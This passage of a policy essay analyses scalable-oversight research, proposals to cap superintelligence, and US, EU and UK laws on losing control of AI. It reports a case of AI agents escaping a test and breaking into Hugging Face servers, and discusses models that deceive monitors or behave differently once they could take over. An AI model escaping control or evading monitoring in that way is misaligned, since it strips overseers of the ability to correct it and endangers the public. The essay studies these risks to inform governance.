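| Game | What the Guard must do | Which side improves more with general ability | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help find the one secret killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing models is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
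| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Guard | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate looks good only because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

These estimates assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Each step is more likely to succeed when the gap is smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is 400 points above the first Guard, and each point of general ability adds a point of skill in the game for both sides. If the game favours neither side, a single 400-point step succeeds 9% of the time. Splitting it into two 200-point steps raises the success rate of each to 24%, but both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives the Guard a head start of 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time, while the two smaller steps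 succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together. Nesting can therefore help only if the game already favours the overseers.

These numbers are extrapolated. A blog post about the research, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points, short of 400. The post also estimates that the Guard's chances fall quickly towards zero at gaps of about 1,000 points, which is even further outside the observed range.

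The games also differ from real oversight. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that had learned to deceive in training might do it better or worse. People can often spot the hidden faults in Backdoor Code. More capable models did better in that game because more of their altered programs worked, not because the faults were harder to spot. The escape was also only part of a story. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of real danger. The finding that the rules of the game matter a great deal is more useful, because developers can try to arrange their work to favour the overseer.

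Engels and colleagues also suggest a way to express the danger over time. Suppose people must succeed at oversight repeatedly, each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure is permanent. The chance of still being in control after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 10%, it falls below half after about 6.6 attempts. That takes six and a half years if developers make one attempt a year, but about nine months if they make one with each new model and finish a model every six weeks. Under these assumptions, slowing down would keep people in control for longer even if it made no single attempt safer.

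Later research has added methods but hasn't solved the problem. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding that weak models can judge strong ones in some conditions, but not when the difference in ability is too large. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers a method with formal guarantees for overseeing agents while they work. It relies partly on conformal methods, which use past cases to set how cautious a system should be. Such guarantees usually require future cases to resemble past ones, but an AI waiting for a chance to take over would deliberately act differently when that chance came.

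*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading developer using methods such as debate in production. Developers use AI monitors, but nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that such controls make it safe to deploy a powerful model that may be misaligned.

### Aligned, but beyond control?

The dangerous systems discussed so far had the wrong goal. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI argued that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." It proposed limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive wrote that society will soon have to decide how much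 smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

The claim makes sense because being well served is different from being in control. An elderly man whose devoted daughter manages all his money may be better off than before. But if he can't follow what she does, he has only her word that she hasn't made a mistake.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) finds the same problem in political theory. Citizens can hold a central bank or a court to account because they can roughly follow and judge what it does. A superintelligence, however, might understand its overseers much better than they understood it. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. By this standard, even a perfectly kind superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective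 way to challenge it.

The opposing view is that an aligned AI would keep people in control if that is what they want. Because it does what they want, it would explain its plans, work at a pace they can follow and accept correction. On this view, an AI that left people unable to control it wouldn't be perfectly aligned. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to change it or shut it down.

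This is a good answer for correction, because people can switch off a corrigible system even if they understand little of what it does. It is weaker on information, which control also requires. Some explanations are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line, but people can't check in the same way whether an economic plan will turn out well in twenty years. They would be choosing between options that the AI had selected and described, and would rarely know when to use the off switch. Rost notes that under one theory of authority, people can judge an expert by results without following the reasoning, but only if they can assess the results independently.

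OpenAI is therefore probably right that people may lose control of even an aligned AI. How much control they lose depends on how much of the AI's work they can check. Nobody has built a perfectly aligned system, and Rost considers it an open question whether a system that can resist correction can be made corrigible.

The proposed limit is harder to defend because it lacks a measure. OpenAI favours perplexity, but that doesn't compare a model with people. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* also acknowledges that nobody knows the lowest possible score, and that near it a small improvement would mean a large leap in ability. A limit set near that score could therefore permit much more capable models than it seemed to.

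In his essay, Pachocki suggests that developers could pass the first limit once they have, for example, a successor to today's tools for monitoring AI models' written reasoning. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't settle how to measure such progress or who would verify it.

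Even so, the idea is stricter than what the company suggested three years earlier. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) raised the possibility of limiting how fast AI's abilities grow each year. AI could still surpass people under such a limit, only more slowly. A limit set relative to people's abilities would stay in place until people could oversee a smarter AI.

### The last free choice

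Suppose a company finishes a superintelligence in December and discovers in January that it has the wrong goal. By January C > R, and the company can no longer control the system. In November it could still have kept control by not finishing the system and giving up the profits it expected. OpenAI accepts that sacrifice in principle, since it writes that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future. If it built one anyway without knowing how to control it, it would be unable to regain control because it had been unwilling to stop development earlier.

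OpenAI acknowledged this risk in 2023, when it wrote, in a passage MIRI quotes, that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocks Altman for worrying about a problem he could do something about. Altman can slow or stop OpenAI's own work, but a company that stops alone leaves the decision to its rivals, so much of the choice belongs to states.

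In reality, nobody would know that it was November. Pachocki writes that it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, agrees that nobody predicted this. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no general test could tell whether a machine is superintelligent. A developer who waits for a clear sign may therefore miss the last chance to stop.

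MIRI concludes that governments should ban the development of superintelligence worldwide until scientists agree that people can build it safely. MIRI would start with an "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would track specialised AI chips and allow advanced work only at a limited number of monitored sites, so that they could shut it down. The same system could stop smaller accidents, such as a swarm of AI agents flooding the internet with traffic. A ban would delay the medical and scientific advances that OpenAI hopes for, possibly by generations, which is how long MIRI thinks solving alignment could take.

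Others hope research will make control possible even after such a system exists. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a plan by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants to use monitoring and aligned AIs to keep misaligned ones below the level at which they could endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path, and that his plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz praises Barak's essay but thinks every plan except not building superintelligence is at least as bad as handing control to AI.

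Past failures don't prove that the research is hopeless. In 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to align superintelligence, then disbanded it ten months later after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said that the company had severely under-resourced it, so its failure is better evidence of the resources OpenAI was willing to commit than of what the problem requires.

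The two camps disagree most about whether lessons from weaker models will carry over to stronger ones. If they do, developers can improve their methods and raise the limit gradually. But if a model starts to behave differently only once it could take over, success with every earlier model will be little evidence that developers can control it. No experiment on a weaker model can fully settle this, which is a good reason to require developers to show that a system is controllable before they build it, rather than require critics to show that it isn't. MIRI and OpenAI both say that some systems should wait until people know how to control them, but MIRI would stop now and OpenAI would stop later, at a point it hasn't yet specified.

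## What laws and outside inspectors can require

MIRI and OpenAI both want some systems held back until people can control them, but neither can force other companies to do this, as a law could. A law can require a company to be able to control its systems, through monitoring, trained staff and a working off switch, and to use that control when something goes wrong. The first requirement keeps C, the cost of control, at a level the company can meet. The second raises B, what the company is willing to pay, because refusing to use control becomes expensive too. Most rules so far emphasize one requirement much more than the other.

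### Three definitions of loss of control

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they meet their obligations under the EU AI Act. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a third definition.

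| Text | What counts as losing control | A developer that could stop its model but doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Outside the definition, since it still has the ability |
| SB 53 | A model evades the control of its developer or user and so risks a catastrophe | Mostly outside |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, outside testing | Inside |

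The EU definition of loss of control almost exactly matches the case where creators can no longer control their AI. It would be a stretch to say it also covers creators who will not use their control, on the grounds that an ability nobody uses isn't reliable. That argument has some support, because the code calls for reading its commitments in light of their purpose, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out. The code deals with unwillingness elsewhere, in signatories' promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. This is a real duty to hold back, though each company proposes its own standard of what is acceptable.

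Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. One of these ways is evading control, which would probably not cover a case where nobody tries to control the model. Another is carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, which could cover a case where the developer was able to monitor its model but did not.

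SB 53's reporting rule is narrower. It requires a report of loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, so the Hugging Face break-in wouldn't count. The break-in might have to be reported under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained to The New York Times that reporting such incidents is still voluntary. That is true under federal law, and California leaves much the same gap by exempting harmless incidents.

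SB 53 also imposes a duty to act, since a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, so it can narrow that duty by promising less. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as proof that a company can prepare one document for the law and another "for real".

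### The EU AI Act: a stop button and somebody to press it

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants or assesses benefit claims. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it, override its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight, including use of the stop button, to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

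None of this applies yet. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules already cover. Neither article of the law would apply to agents in a developer's own tests, because both concern systems in use.

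A competent overseer may still approve everything without checking. Suppose an official reviews 240 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day, which allows two minutes for each, and the software gets 2% of them wrong. Approving every decision makes the official right 98% of the time. To find the five or so mistakes, the official would have to study all 240 cases properly, and the queue would grow. Article 14 mentions the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, which it calls automation bias, but requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Neither article sets a minimum time per decision.

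An office could test its overseers by slipping in cases with known errors and counting how many they catch. If they catch two in twenty, the office has no effective oversight, even though a person reviews each case and can stop the system. Whether the office is unwilling or unable to fix this depends on whether it can afford more staff. A ministry that could afford enough staff to spend ten minutes on each case, but allows only two, is unwilling.

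### The American bills and the British alternative

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran said he wanted to make sure that "humans keep the capability to control the technology we build" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

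The bill would mostly ensure that companies are able to control their models. They would have to keep the means to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. If the Department of Homeland Security decided that an incident had occurred, it could order a company to use those means, and an appeal wouldn't suspend the order. Without an order, the bill doesn't expressly require a company to stop a model it knows is out of control.

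A company that defied an order would be fined up to $20 million a day. If it earned $30 billion a year from a model, it would take in about $82 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still come out ahead. The government could also seek a court order, which would probably worry the company more than the fine.

The other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would do more to inform the government. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, give it unredacted records and access to staff, and undergo an assessment at least every six months. The verifier could recommend corrections but not order them. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary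 of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

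It isn't clear that either bill would have stopped the incident that prompted them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the Kill Switch Act would apply, since it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems offered to outsiders. The break-in began in a test, and most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the break-in wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines that as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion still applies.

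The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control provision has no exception for testing. If OpenAI's responders knew enough on 27 June to believe they had lost control, a report would have been due by 30 June, eleven days before agents broke into Hugging Face. But an emergency order requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, so the government would probably have known about the agents but been unable to stop them. The Kill Switch Act has a category of incident with no minimum harm, so under that act the government might have had the power to stop the agents but never received a report about them.

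Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to bill in seven weeks, which the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* praises as fast for Congress, but more than four months have passed since then. The Kill Switch Act is in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wants a vote before the session ends on 3 January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Lori Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would add audits of AI that helps build its successors. It would also leave stricter state laws in place, whereas the original would have blocked states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

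Other proposals vary widely in ambition:

- Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would set up a framework for testing models before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling agents, as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains.
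- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, Common Dreams reports.

Only the last would impose a duty to hold back that doesn't depend on an official first finding something wrong with a particular model.

The British government has rejected a kill switch and is seeking an international agreement. A switch in London could cut off British users, but it couldn't stop a model that an American company trains and runs in the United States. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026)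 reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants such principles before any British AI bill. For now, Britain proposes that people must keep control of AI but doesn't require anyone to have the means to control it or to use them.

### Inspectors inside the companies

A safety report's value depends on what the company chooses to include. To address this, Amodei's September essay proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

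CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms under which six METR staff have worked inside Anthropic since October. They get company computers, desks and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, for example, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish.

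Excluding architecture may matter a good deal, because some designs let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. METR therefore can't directly examine one of the choices that determine how well anyone can monitor the model.

OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. The companies still choose their evaluators and control much of what those evaluators see. Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a laboratory should evaluate it. Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible. The White House accord also encourages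 outside audits, but it is voluntary.

Six people are also very few. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while METR's staff will spend most of their time keeping up with the reading. His firm works in AI security, so he has some interest in calling for more scrutiny. But he is probably right, since three investigators at OpenAI had to leave most of their reading to AI.

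An evaluator at OpenAI in June could have seen the alert, asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue, and recorded their answer. That might have been enough to stop the run, since people decide differently when they know they will have to explain themselves. But if OpenAI had continued anyway, the evaluator could only have published the findings, which takes time, and the agents reached Hugging Face two weeks after the alert.

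### Amodei's five principles

In November Amodei wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on seeing what it is doing and partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". He then proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes most fully.

| Principle | What it requires | Explanation it addresses |
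|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments when training starts, when internal use starts and at release, and publication of serious incidents | Unwillingness, mainly inattention |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with power to stop release, training or internal use if the risk is unacceptable | Unwillingness |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's | Unwillingness, mainly inattention |
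| Waiting period | A delay before a new model helps build the next | Both, since researchers get time to understand the model |
| Standards tied to capability | No training or deployment of a model that reaches a given level of ability without matching safety and security | Exhausted capacity, as well as unwillingness |

Unlike the others, the principle on standards applies whatever the developer's motives. A company has to stop if it is unable or unwilling to make a model safe enough. This makes it the only principle suited to a superintelligence, as long as the authority applies it before training. It also requires knowing what "safe enough" means at each level, and nobody yet knows that for the most capable systems.

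Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. Liability affects B because a company that expects to pay for an accident has more reason to prevent it. It does little to prevent a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage or no courts remained to hear a lawsuit.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if catastrophe was imminent. Bullock suggests testing Anthropic by writing the strong bill Amodei describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

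### Cost, capture and ignorance

The objection about cost to small developers is weakest against the rules as written, because they apply only to large companies. The FRONTIER Act's verification duty covers only companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Kill Switch Act applies once a system brings in $500 million in annual revenue. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June proposal has a similar threshold and also covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

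Industry's complaint about conflicting state laws is stronger. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the trade group's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 passed. The group also estimates that a single federal rulebook would save the government $600 billion, but this figure rests on its own assumptions. Federal law could solve the problem by setting a maximum rather than a minimum that states may exceed, but a weak federal law would then override stronger state ones.

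High thresholds could miss dangerous models, which will probably take less computing to train as methods improve. The FRONTIER Act lets the government raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a small company with an efficient and dangerous model could escape most of the duties. Anthropic's proposal would eventually replace computing thresholds with tests of what models can do.

Sacks and other critics fear that the big companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Companies can also capture inspectors they pay. The FRONTIER Act has some decent protections against this. Annual auditors can't have a financial stake in the developer, their fee can't depend on the result, and a verifier that loses its independence loses its licence. But the developer still picks its verifier, so a lenient one would attract customers. It would risk little except its licence, because verifiers would be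 immune from almost all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe.

The hardest objection to answer is that regulators understand less than the companies. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, cited by Common Dreams, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so case-by-case approval could give reckless development official approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a proposed federal framework. A government centre would have to evaluate each model before release but couldn't block any of them, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline.

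Much useful inspection doesn't require understanding the model. An auditor can check whether monitors were running, who received an alert and whether anybody followed it up, which were the failures at OpenAI. For questions that do require understanding the model, the default matters when nobody knows the answer. If an overworked agency's silence counts as approval, the developer benefits from the uncertainty. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, a shutdown order stands if the department doesn't answer a company's petition against it within five days. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to new models by making developers wait until they can show they have control. This would sometimes hold back a harmless model, though nobody knows how often.

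### A button nobody has to press

A shutdown rule needs both a duty to stop and a requirement to have the means to stop quickly, as two events at OpenAI illustrate. On 27 June, staff could have stopped the run, but no law or company rule required them to. On 19 July, the company wanted to stop its tests but probably lacked the means to do so quickly, so a legal duty to stop would have added a fine without making the shutdown any faster.

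A law could cover both unwillingness and inability to stop an AI by setting two time limits. A company would have to pause a run within, say, 30 minutes of a severe alert unless it could show the alert was false, which is already OpenAI's internal rule. It would also have to prove in unannounced drills that it could halt every agent within ten minutes of deciding to. Together, the limits allow 40 minutes, which is short compared with the 13 hours the agents took to spread through Hugging Face's servers, but later agents may spread much faster.

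Shutdown drills can't guarantee that a model will shut down in real use, because a model that shuts down in an exercise may not do so when it has a reason to resist. The law would have to apply to such a model before it is trained.
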